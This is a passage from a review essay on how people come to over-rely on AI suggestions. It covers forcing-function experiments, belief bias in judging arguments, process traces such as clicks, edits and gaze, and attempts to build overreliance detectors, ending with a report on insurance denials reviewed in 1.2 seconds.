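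People in the high group also followed wrong suggestions more often than the others did, both with the ordinary designs (77% versus 50%) and with the forcing functions (57% versus 37%). The low group's rates were lower because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient, which doesn't count as overreliance, and not because they caught more errors. A low rate of overreliance can therefore reflect confusion as well as good judgement when a task has more than two possible answers.

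The high group trusted and liked the forcing functions less than the ordinary designs, while the low group's ratings did not clearly differ between the two. If designers made the forcing functions optional, the people who benefit most from them might be the first to switch them off.

### Writing an answer before seeing the AI's

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested forcing functions on people who had to write answers rather than choose them. The 34 participants, all employees of a large company, answered eight questions about topics such as parental leave and travel expenses. Each question came with a reference document, averaging 555 words, and a reply suggested by an AI. Four of the suggestions were wrong but plausible.

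Each participant had one of three features on half of the questions. *Formulate* required participants to write their own reply before the AI's appeared, and *Read First* showed them the document before the rest of the task. *Highlight* marked passages in the document that resembled the AI's reply. It is a forcing function only in a loose sense, because highlighting doesn't make anyone stop or commit to a view. One participant complained that it usually marked the wrong passage.

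The researchers scored the final replies on six yes-or-no questions about quality. Replies averaged 5.77 when the AI's suggestion was right and 4.34 when it was wrong. The features did not detectably reduce this drop (p = 0.51), and no single feature stood out. With 34 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The participants may also have had little room to improve. Raters judged that participants had used the AI's text for 91.6% of the right suggestions and 13.3% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. This estimate is probably too high, because a correct reply written unaided would resemble the AI's correct reply, and raters could easily have counted it as use. But people with a short document in front of them clearly rejected most of the wrong suggestions.

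Comparing the first replies with the final texts shows that some people added the AI's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two conflicted. In a question about hotel bookings for private travel, the AI wrongly said that the employee could use the company's credit card. One final reply repeated this and then gave the correct rule, which was to use a personal card. Because the reply combined both answers, a switch fraction would not capture the change, and a researcher who recorded only whether the correct rule appeared would have counted the reply as a success.

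A first reply can also reveal AI influence that other traces do not show. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then submitted a reply based on the AI's wrong suggestion without pressing the copy button. Raters found that people had used the AI's text in 142 replies, and in 45 of those they had not pressed the button.

Forcing people to write first may also affect what they do when they aren't forced. On questions without the forcing feature, people in the *Formulate* group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the *Highlight* group. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who found writing first tiresome saved effort when they could. If so, an experiment that measures only forced decisions will overstate the benefit of forcing.

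### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems often present a plan for a task along with the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find its faults. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft by the language model GPT-4o. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so it contained the same error.

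Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered any questions their group received, rated it again and wrote feedback. The 45 people in the *Assumptions* group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, from a list or in their own words. The 50 in the *WhatIf* group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 did both exercises, and a control group of 60 just clicked a button to proceed.

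The researchers counted participants as overrelying if their feedback accepted a plan with a planted error. Overreliance was lowest in the *Assumptions* group and highest in the *WhatIf* group, a clear difference (p = 0.008), but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions over asking what would happen if a step failed, but gives little support for asking either question over asking none. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, although participants rated the combination as more helpful.

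The control group also faced some forcing, which may have hidden a benefit. Unlike people who simply receive a plan from a chatbot, its members had to give two ratings and write feedback, and could earn a bonus if the feedback was good.

The results also contradict each other. The *Assumptions* group gave the most accurate feedback in the simple averages, but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks (33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the *WhatIf* group). The model also shows higher accuracy on the flawed plans, whereas the simple averages show lower accuracy. The likely reason for both reversals is that the researchers coded right and wrong feedback the wrong way round in the model. Even if so, they report both p = 0.002 and p = 0.33 for the difference between the *Assumptions* and control groups, so the size of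 any benefit remains unclear.

Ghosh and colleagues used changed ratings as a trace of reconsideration. The *Assumptions* group changed its ratings most often, but the difference from the control group was no longer clear after adjustment. In the adjusted model, a changed rating was associated with accuracy (p = 0.06), but the paper describes this association once as lower accuracy and once as fewer mistakes. The result can't support either reading until it is clear how the researchers coded the feedback.

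Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a changed rating is not enough to show that a forcing function worked. Their measure doesn't record the direction of the change, so someone who becomes more satisfied with a flawed plan scores the same as someone who becomes less satisfied. People with a more open-minded thinking style also changed their ratings less often. They may have considered the plan properly before first rating it, in which case an unchanged rating would be a good sign.

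In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud as they worked under the different conditions. Both exercises led people back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When the interface required them to state an assumption, they returned to a step and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that was not in the source. But another participant said the *WhatIf* questions had interrupted their own thinking, so a forced response may also replace a better evaluation that was already under way.

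### Withheld explanations and a null result

Designers can also force people to think by giving them only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

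Full explanations may have worked better because they made the answers easier to check. Adding up the distances along a complete path is quicker than finding the shortest path, but someone who sees only part of the path has to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Withholding information can therefore make people work harder without giving them what they need to catch the error.

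*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. Predicting violence is much harder than spotting rice in a photograph. People who stop to think about a patient's risk may have no evidence that would show a recommendation is wrong, and then no forcing function would be likely to help much.

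Most of these experiments report accuracy or overreliance, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used d′ and c as its main outcomes. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text, either without AI or with one of four AI designs. Three of the designs gave a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fourth gave evidence and information about uncertainty but no recommendation, so people had to reach their own verdict.

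### Compelled and voluntary responses

In click logs and edit histories, a missing action is often more informative than a recorded one. Making a step compulsory removes this information, because everyone who finishes the task has completed the step.

A forcing function such as a compulsory objection box can improve judgement but make the presence of an objection useless as a trace of it. Suppose 100 people read the flawed speed-limit argument, and 30 evaluate it properly. Twenty of the 30 fill in an optional box for objections, as do seven of the other 70, who object to something trivial. Of the 27 people who wrote an objection, 74% evaluated the argument properly. The designer then makes the box compulsory, which prompts another 15 people to evaluate the argument. Now 45 people evaluate it, but all 100 fill in the box, so a completed box no longer helps identify which people evaluated the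 argument.

What people write in a compulsory box could still be useful. If 36 of the 45 people who evaluated the argument name the bad inference, and four of the other 55 name it by luck, then 90% of those who name it evaluated the argument. A compulsory box could be better than an optional one because it also collects objections from people who noticed the flaw but wouldn't have bothered to write it down.

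Some of the students' justifications in *Think Before You Accept* named a logical error, while others called a change "unnecessary". Both would satisfy a form that demands a reason, but only the first kind identifies a fault that a sound suggestion wouldn't have.

Researchers who score objections should ask whether each one would still apply if the flaw were absent, because even a specific objection might not show that the reader's verdict depends on whether the argument is sound. In a sound version of the speed-limit argument, collisions across the region would have stayed level, and the town would have ruled out other causes of the town's own fall in collisions. A reader who has to object might write that two years is a short period, but she could write this about either version. The objection that the region improved just as much applies only to the flawed version.

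Requiring people to write an objection could also make them reject more sound arguments, since anyone who has just written down a fault has a reason to take it seriously. Asking for an assumption or for the strongest reason on each side might do less harm, but an experiment would have to include sound arguments to test this.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are better measures than the switch fraction because they account for the direction of a changed answer and whether the AI was right. But they require an answer key, and they partly measure success themselves, so it is nearly circular to say that people who make correct changes discriminate well. A useful trace would predict how the same people judge other items.

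Some designs require a minimum amount of effort but let people do more. Ghosh and colleagues required people in the *Assumptions* group to consider only one step of the plan, but participants considered several on average. The extra steps are a trace of voluntary effort. The published analysis counts the steps but does not relate them to accuracy, so it does not show whether people who considered more steps found more errors. Raees and Papangelis found this gap in the wider literature too, where researchers add features to make people engage with advice but rarely measure how people engage with those features.

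These experiments leave open whether a forced response predicts discrimination as well as the same response given freely. Researchers could randomly assign readers to an optional or a compulsory objection box and give each reader a mixture of sound and flawed arguments. Coders who didn't know which version a reader had seen would judge whether each objection identified a real flaw. The researchers could then test how well the objections in each group predicted readers' d′ on a later set of arguments with no box. They could also use that set to check whether readers who had been required to object kept evaluating arguments when objections were no longer required.

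## Traces for arguments that no source can settle

The official could open every source the AI cites without finding one that evaluates the step from the collision figures to the conclusion. Judging whether a conclusion follows differs from checking a fact because the error is in the inference from one sentence to another, and readers often already have an opinion about the conclusion.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give this example of an invalid one:

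> All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true, but the premises don't rule out that things other than flowers have petals. The same reasoning would show that cats are dogs, since all dogs are mammals and all cats are mammals.

Looking things up doesn't expose this flaw and may hide it, because a reader who searches for the conclusion will find that it is true. Searching for the first premise may show that it is false, since some flowers, such as those of grasses, have no petals. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every flower had petals.

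### Four traces of the same argument

Suppose Ana and Ben each find the rose argument in an AI's draft and have to decide whether the conclusion follows. Ana is fooled and Ben isn't. Their records might look like this:

| | Ana accepts the argument | Ben rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Click count | 1 (a page confirming that roses are flowers) | 0 |
| Timer | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Edit log | Rewords both premises | Changes "All flowers" to "Only flowers" |
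| Transcript | "Flowers have petals, roses have petals, and yes, a rose is a flower." | "Cats and dogs are both mammals, but a cat isn't a dog." |

Ana looks like the more careful reader by clicks and edit distance, and their reading times don't distinguish them. Ben's edit changes just three characters, but it repairs the argument, because the conclusion follows if only flowers have petals. Someone has to read his edit or transcript and follow the argument to see that he found the flaw.

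Ana's verdict can mislead too. If the AI had concluded from the same premises that no roses are flowers, she would probably have rejected the argument. She would have been right, but she would have been reacting to the conclusion rather than the inference.

A single "accept" button is also ambiguous, because Ana may be accepting the conclusion, which is true, or the argument for it, which is bad. Experimenters can ask her whether the conclusion follows, but ordinary chatbots and document editors don't include that question. The difference matters if Ana later trusts the same reasoning for a conclusion she can't check.

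### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Trippas and colleagues reproduce the acceptance rates from a classic 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard. The d′ and c values below are calculated from those rates.

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (H) | Invalid arguments accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% | 0 | −1.41 |
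| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% | 1.30 | 0.75 |

When the conclusion was believable, people accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones. For decades, most theorists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. Trippas and colleagues tested this interpretation by reanalysing 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believability mainly made people readier to call any argument valid, which is a shift in criterion. It did not generally affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, though this effect varied with their reasoning ability.

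Researchers who plant errors in arguments therefore need both valid and invalid arguments for conclusions that readers like and for conclusions they dislike. If readers like the conclusion of every flawed argument, they will seem unable to find flaws, and if they dislike every one, they will seem better at finding flaws than they are.

### Readers who slow down and accept anyway

Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, timed 48 students as they judged 16 syllogisms. Labels hid the premises and the conclusion. Clicking a label revealed the text until the student moved the mouse away, so a program could record how long the student looked at each line. Half of the syllogisms had their terms in an order that people find harder to follow.

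| Order of terms | Conclusion | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Believable | 76% | 71% | 0.15 | −0.63 |
| Easier | Unbelievable | 72% | 36% | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| Harder | Believable | 88% | 61% | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Harder | Unbelievable | 60% | 25% | 0.93 | 0.21 |

When the conclusion was believable, students spent longer on the premises of invalid arguments than on those of valid ones (p = 0.001). This is selective checking, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Yazan and colleagues found in clicks on sources. But slowing down did not reliably lead to the right verdict. With the easier order, students accepted almost as many invalid arguments with believable conclusions as valid ones. They told the two apart much better with the harder order, although the order had no detectable effect on how long they spent on the premises. Each acceptance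 rate is based on only 96 judgements, so the difference between the two orders may be partly chance.

Spending longer on the premises didn't always indicate a flaw either. Students spent longer on the premises of valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable (p = 0.027). Stupple and Ball think that people slow down when logic and belief point to different answers. If so, a long pause over the rose argument suggests that its conclusion doesn't follow, but a long pause over an argument for something the reader disbelieves may mean that the argument is valid. A researcher therefore has to know what the reader believed beforehand to interpret the pause.

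Time spent on the conclusion itself was easier to interpret. Students looked longer at conclusions that didn't follow, whether or not they were believable (p = 0.001). But this is a difference between averages, so it doesn't show that students who looked longer judged better.

A later experiment, *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011), divided participants into three groups by how often they gave the logically correct answer. The most biased group answered quickly. The least biased group took longer, especially over invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The middle group was also slower than the most biased one, but belief still influenced its answers. So although very quick answers were a sign of bias in this experiment, participants who answered slowly could still be biased.

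People can react to a conflict between logic and belief even when they give the wrong answer. In *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, Purcell, Roberts and colleagues (2023) found that such conflicts affected response times, gaze shifts and pupil size, including when people who had been asked about logic answered according to belief. The conflicts also had an effect when people only had to say whether the conclusion was believable. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* reports similar results when people had little time to answer, and interprets them as support for the idea that people can sense validity without deliberating.

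Ana's pupils might therefore react to the rose argument much as Ben's do. Scalp recordings reliably detected AI hallucinations only when readers had recognised them as false, but a reader can see that the rose argument fails from the argument alone. Even so, neither a bodily reaction nor a long decision time shows how the reader resolved the conflict.

### Correct steps with the wrong conclusion

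An AI usually gives a longer argument than a single syllogism. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of an AI's response affects how well people judge its reasoning. They gave 24 people, mostly professionals, 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which covers skills such as recognising assumptions, drawing deductions and evaluating arguments. For each question, participants read a step-by-step analysis by ChatGPT (using GPT-5) with a yes-or-no conclusion, and judged whether the response was correct.

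Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the steps intact but made the conclusion wrong. For the rose argument, such a response would explain that other things might have petals too, then state that the conclusion follows. Participants could have caught this kind of error without outside knowledge by checking the conclusion against the steps.

The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues divided them into three groups by length. They estimated with a statistical model that people rejected 25% of the short wrong responses, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. The table shows these results as acceptance rates.

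| Length of response | Correct responses accepted (H) | Wrong responses accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.32 | −0.66 |

People were good at telling right responses from wrong ones only when the responses were of medium length, which the researchers call a potential "sweet spot". But each question came with a response of only one length, so the questions with medium responses may have been easier. There were also only seven wrong responses across the three lengths, an average of two or three per length, so one obvious contradiction could account for much of the difference. The estimates are imprecise too. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which people rejected wrong responses was 13% to 42% for short responses and 36% to 71% for medium ones. A better test would prepare each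 response at all three lengths and show each version to different people.

The experiment provides firmer evidence that people often accept a conclusion that the AI's own steps contradict. Friedman and colleagues did not record reading time, so they can't tell whether people skimmed the long responses. They did ask for a written reason for each judgement, and many participants noticed the contradiction. One identified the planted error, writing that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The researchers have so far examined the reasons only informally, and have not reported how often people who noticed a contradiction rejected the response.

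### Questions instead of explanations

An AI that detects a flaw can explain it or ask a question that leads the reader to it. For the rose argument, it could explain that having petals doesn't make something a flower, or ask whether anything other than a flower might have petals.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People were better at recognising logically flawed statements when the AI asked them questions than when it gave them direct explanations or no feedback. This is striking because the AI was always correct, so people who received explanations could have succeeded just by believing them.

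For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether questions help people resist an AI that is wrong. If people judged flawed statements better, the reason could also be that they had become more suspicious of all statements, unless they still judged valid ones as accurately as before.

MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources. This could confuse a researcher who counts clicks, because opening more sources might help people judge whether a premise is true but wouldn't tell them whether the conclusion follows.

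Designers have since built on the idea. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents it as an example of good design, but warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. The tool in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) has a language model write eight critical questions and three search queries for each passage it flags as fallacious.

Much of the later evidence consists of people's impressions:

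- In a pilot of the writing tool *Critical Inker* (2026), three people saw their logical flaws highlighted and four discussed them with a questioning chatbot. One of the four said the tool "let me think for myself", while another said it had asked about something the next sentences answered.
- *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) includes a questionnaire on which of two chatbots challenged people more and which helped them more to understand validity.
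- *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that an AI's questions did not substantially change how accurate people thought it was.

A reader can feel challenged by a chatbot without becoming any better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) also tested whether people notice bad logic when an AI is trying to deceive them. They had 589 people rate 20 statements on a five-point scale before and after an AI's feedback. Some of the feedback was deceptive, and some deceptive explanations did not logically support the AI's verdict. When the AI argued that a false headline was true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (an estimated difference of 0.35 points, p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that some people noticed that the explanation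 did not support the verdict.

The results for true headlines make that less certain. The AI argued that these headlines were false, so people who noticed an invalid explanation should have believed the headline more. Belief was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower, although that could be chance (p = 0.13). Taken at face value, the two estimates look more like a general drop in belief than readers catching bad arguments. Higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not detectably protect people from deceptive explanations.

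Help from an AI may also improve a person's verdicts without improving her judgement. In a four-week study of 67 people, described in MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, participants were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while a chatbot was assisting them. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gained no lasting ability to detect it alone. The participants judged news rather than the validity of arguments, but readers who learn to answer an AI's questions about an argument might likewise not learn to ask their own.

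### Thinking harder to defend a view

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people judge arguments on subjects they care about, such as the death penalty. Fifty-four students rated two opposing arguments on each of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might receive it, and another was that it should be kept because it stops a criminal from offending again. The students were told to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true.

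On five of the seven issues, students with strong views rated arguments against their own side much weaker than arguments for it, and spent longer reading the opposing arguments. The students then had three minutes per issue to list their thoughts about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, those who opposed the conclusion wrote more refutations than those who agreed with it. Two coders who did not know the students' views agreed almost perfectly on which thoughts supported the conclusion and which refuted it (κ = 0.97).

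Students on both sides read the same arguments, so differences in argument quality can't explain these results. Longer reading and more objections were signs of disagreement. If researchers scored a student by her reading time and objections, she would look like an independent thinker whenever the AI opposed her views and a careless one whenever it agreed with them.

In experiments described in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with a person's beliefs affected her ratings of political arguments about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Binghamton University describes a study in which people who read a mock candidate's statements that conflicted with their own politics thought longer and argued in more depth, but to defend what they already believed. More knowledge may not help. *Motivated Skepticism in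 the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports that reading arguments for and against an issue made attitudes more extreme, especially among the most politically sophisticated people.

This extra scrutiny can be reasonable, because someone with good evidence for her view has grounds to suspect that an argument against it contains a mistake. But whether a conclusion follows from a premise doesn't depend on her view, and she'll miss flaws in the arguments that support it if she checks only those that oppose it.

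Reading time isn't even a reliable sign of which side a reader is on. In the eye-tracking study *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, college students who read about genetically modified foods spent a larger share of their time on passages that supported their views, and returned to those passages more often. This may differ from Edwards and Smith's results because the tasks were different. Students who have to rate an argument they disagree with may look for its weaknesses, while those who can move freely around a text may look for support.

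### Reasons that identify the flaw

Some traces contain a reader's reason, which a coder can compare with the argument's actual flaw. For example, the reader may name the premise she rejects, restate the inference or give a counterexample.

A reader can object to a premise and still miss the flaw in an argument. If she rejects the rose argument because some flowers have no petals, she is right about flowers but hasn't noticed the bad inference. She could make the same objection to a valid argument (all flowers have petals, all roses are flowers, so all roses have petals).

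A restatement is useful only if it makes explicit what the argument is missing. "It says roses are flowers because they have petals" is accurate, but Ana could have written it. "It assumes that anything with petals is a flower" identifies the missing premise.

For an argument like this one, a counterexample is the best trace. Ben's remark about cats and dogs describes an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. Valid arguments have no such counterexamples, so even a reader who objects to everything can't produce a genuine one for them. A coder can check a counterexample without knowing anything else about the reader. A false counterexample to a valid argument may also show that the reader is objecting out of habit.

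Very few studies have scored reasons like these and compared the scores with correct verdicts, so the case for counterexamples rests more on logic than on data. Edwards and Smith coded whether thoughts were for or against a conclusion, but not whether they identified a real flaw. Byrd and colleagues compared reasons with correct answers on the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, but they coded only whether a person had given a reason, without judging its quality.

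Luleå University of Technology's *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* comes closer to scoring quality. Thirty-six master's students each wrote a counterargument to an AI's argument on one of four topics, such as the claim that a statistically non-significant result indicates no difference. An expert, fellow students and several AI models rated the counterarguments on their logic and other qualities. Ratings were typically favourable, although the expert was stricter about logic. Most of the AI models agreed only weakly with the expert (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper concludes that writing counterarguments promotes critical thinking. But every student had to oppose the AI, so a good score doesn't show that the student would have accepted a sound argument.

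Counterexamples are also harder to score outside formal logic. Even good evidence about speed limits only makes a conclusion probable, so a reader can always imagine a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The coder then has to judge whether that case is a serious alternative. A useful parallel to the official's argument would be the claim that a cold remedy works because its users recover within a week, when people who take nothing recover just as fast. In both arguments, the improvement also happened without the supposed cause.

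Readers who correctly accept an argument leave less to score than readers who correctly reject one. Ben can show in one sentence why the rose argument fails. A reader who accepts a valid argument can explain why the conclusion must follow, but her explanation may only repeat the argument. She can also write that she looked for a counterexample and found none, but a reader who never looked could write the same thing.

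## Combining traces into detectors and using them to check oversight

Coders can learn a lot about a reader's judgement from a counterexample the reader writes, but most chatbot users never write one. A program can log everyone's clicks, scrolls, pauses and edits, but each of these is weak evidence of how well a person judges. Researchers have therefore started to combine them into detectors, which are programs that estimate whether someone is relying too much on an AI.

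A working detector would be most useful while the AI is still giving correct answers. Someone who accepts ten correct answers without reading them has made no mistakes, but she would probably accept a wrong answer too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking behaviour such as source clicks, because little checking combined with heavy reliance may signal overreliance even when the usual measures show no problem.

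### How weak traces add up

Suppose that careful and careless reviews differ by g standard deviations on each of n traces, and that any two traces have a correlation of r among reviews of the same kind. If the traces are normally distributed, the best combination of them separates careful from careless reviews by this many standard deviations:

g × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

Viewing times in Lyell and colleagues' study of medical students had a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to classify a scenario correctly 54% of the time. Combining 25 unrelated traces of that strength would widen the gap to 1.0 and raise accuracy to 69%. If the correlation between the traces were 0.5, the gap would be only 0.28 and accuracy 56%. Mouse and keyboard traces overlap a lot, because someone who spends longer on a page also tends to scroll and pause more. Logging more of them may therefore add little.

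Researchers first used such logs to judge crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, describe the "task fingerprinting" of Rzeszotarski and Kittur, who recorded workers' clicks, scrolls and key presses to capture how they did a task. Others used behavioural traces to select workers in advance or to predict how well they would mark up web pages. Crowd work suits this method because many people do the same task on the same page, whereas two conversations with a chatbot may have little in common.

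### Five patterns in the logs of 77 people

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in the logs of 77 people from two universities. Participants worked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and to defend it when challenged. They had 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without
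- summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, with 11 planted errors in the chatbot's version
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors in the chatbot's suggestions

Each person received one overreliance score per task. For the ranking task, the score was how much further the person's ranking was from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it. For the other two tasks, it was the share of planted errors that ended up in the person's text.

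The analysis had five steps.

1. A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolls, key presses, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the ranking, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.
2. They cut each log into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.
3. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, turned the actions in each window into a code of 64 numbers. Similar sequences of actions tend to get similar codes.
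4. A clustering program grouped windows whose codes were close together.
5. The researchers assigned held-out windows to the clusters. They kept a cluster if the overreliance scores of its original and held-out windows did not differ significantly and the two averages were within 0.15 of each other.

Of the 154 clusters, 54 passed, and 18 of those had significantly high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues then read typical sequences from the clusters, compared them with participants' own accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

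| Pattern | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards | 32 |
| Reading at the start | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolled through the task page with occasional pauses | 22 and 13 |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked several items alone | 25 |
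| Moving around the text | Summary | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and made small changes | 34 |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window | Not found | 9 |

The hesitation pattern is the most surprising, because a long pause followed by a question looks like careful evaluation. Several of these people questioned the chatbot, for instance by objecting that there is no air on the moon, and then accepted its answer. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me".

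### Why the patterns are not yet a detector

Every window is given the score for the whole task. If someone reads the article carefully for two minutes and then pastes in the chatbot's summary, the windows from both activities get the same high score, so the method can't determine which activity led to the errors. The number of windows also greatly exaggerates the amount of data. A 15-minute task contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, each overlapping the next by 59 seconds. Sixty people would supply about 50,000 windows but only 60 scores.

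The check on held-out data was easy to pass. A cluster with an ordinary mix of people would have near-average scores in both sets of windows, and 36 of the 54 clusters that passed had no clear link to high or low overreliance. If windows from the same person fell in both sets, their scores would match automatically. Liu and colleagues left out one participant at a time when they validated the autoencoders, but they do not say whether they split the data by person for the cluster check.

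Pasting is also too close to the outcome. Liu and colleagues scored the trip by counting the chatbot's errors in the final itinerary, and those errors got there when people pasted whole paragraphs. A detector that counts pastes would therefore partly measure overreliance after it had happened. The reading at the start is a more interesting trace because it came before any errors could enter the text.

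The scores measure overreliance, not how well participants told good chatbot output from bad. The chatbot's summary also contained accurate statements, but nobody scored whether participants kept them. A participant who ignored the chatbot and wrote a poor summary from memory could score zero, and so could one who submitted an almost empty itinerary. Some participants with low scores said they had written most of the summary themselves. They may have been good at judging the chatbot's text, or they may hardly have used it.

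Several patterns come from only a few people. Nine showed the hesitation pattern, and seven were in the cluster that kept returning to the chatbot. The hesitation pattern may also depend on the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot never admitted a mistake, so questioning it could only bring more false arguments. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual. A detector trained on Liu and colleagues' logs might therefore flag behaviour that helps people in other settings.

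Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same patterns. But they propose interfaces that respond to the patterns, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly, or by limiting how fast a hasty reader can scroll. They have not tested whether these measures improve judgement.

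### Testing a detector on new people and tasks

To test a detector properly, researchers would fix its settings and then apply it to people and a task that were not in its training data. Liu and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each task, and only the reading pattern appeared in more than one. The AI's output should include sound and flawed versions of the same items, and the detector should predict which ones a person will judge correctly. It should also do better than a simple rule, such as flagging anyone who pastes a whole paragraph.

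Researchers would also have to report false alarms, which matter most when careless reviews are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are careless, and a detector flags 80% of those but also 20% of the careful ones. It flags 80 careless reviews and 180 careful ones, so 69% of the flagged reviews are careful. That error rate may be acceptable if the only result is a reminder to check a number, but it would make the detector a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

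### Assistants that follow a reader's gaze

Some detectors use gaze instead of mouse movements. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, gave 36 people smart glasses that tracked their eyes as they read short passages on subjects such as inflation. Every half second, a language model received an image of the scene with a red dot where the person was looking, and recorded the word or object under the dot. After the person finished reading, the model used these records to guess what had been difficult, and a voice assistant offered help.

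People recalled more facts with this assistant than with one that had only the text (96.3% versus 88.9%), but they did not do detectably better on questions testing deeper understanding (51.9% versus 49.1%). They also rated its account of their difficulties as more accurate (5.5 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale). But the system sometimes mistook rereading for confusion. One participant complained that the passages it flagged "were the parts I understood the best", and another had skimmed a section because the topic was familiar.

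A third participant struggled to understand how the earth's plates relate to the layer beneath them, and doubted that eye tracking could ever detect this. The flaw in the speed-limit argument is also in how two statements relate, and the official could look at both collision figures for a long time without comparing them. Danry and colleagues conclude that gaze is a probabilistic cue. They also tested help with reading, not judgements of an AI's claims, so their results don't establish that gaze can detect overreliance.

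### A lawsuit over 1.2 seconds

Lawyers and journalists already use process traces as evidence of whether human review took place. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system flags requests whose combination of procedure and diagnosis is not on an approved list. Former employees said the doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

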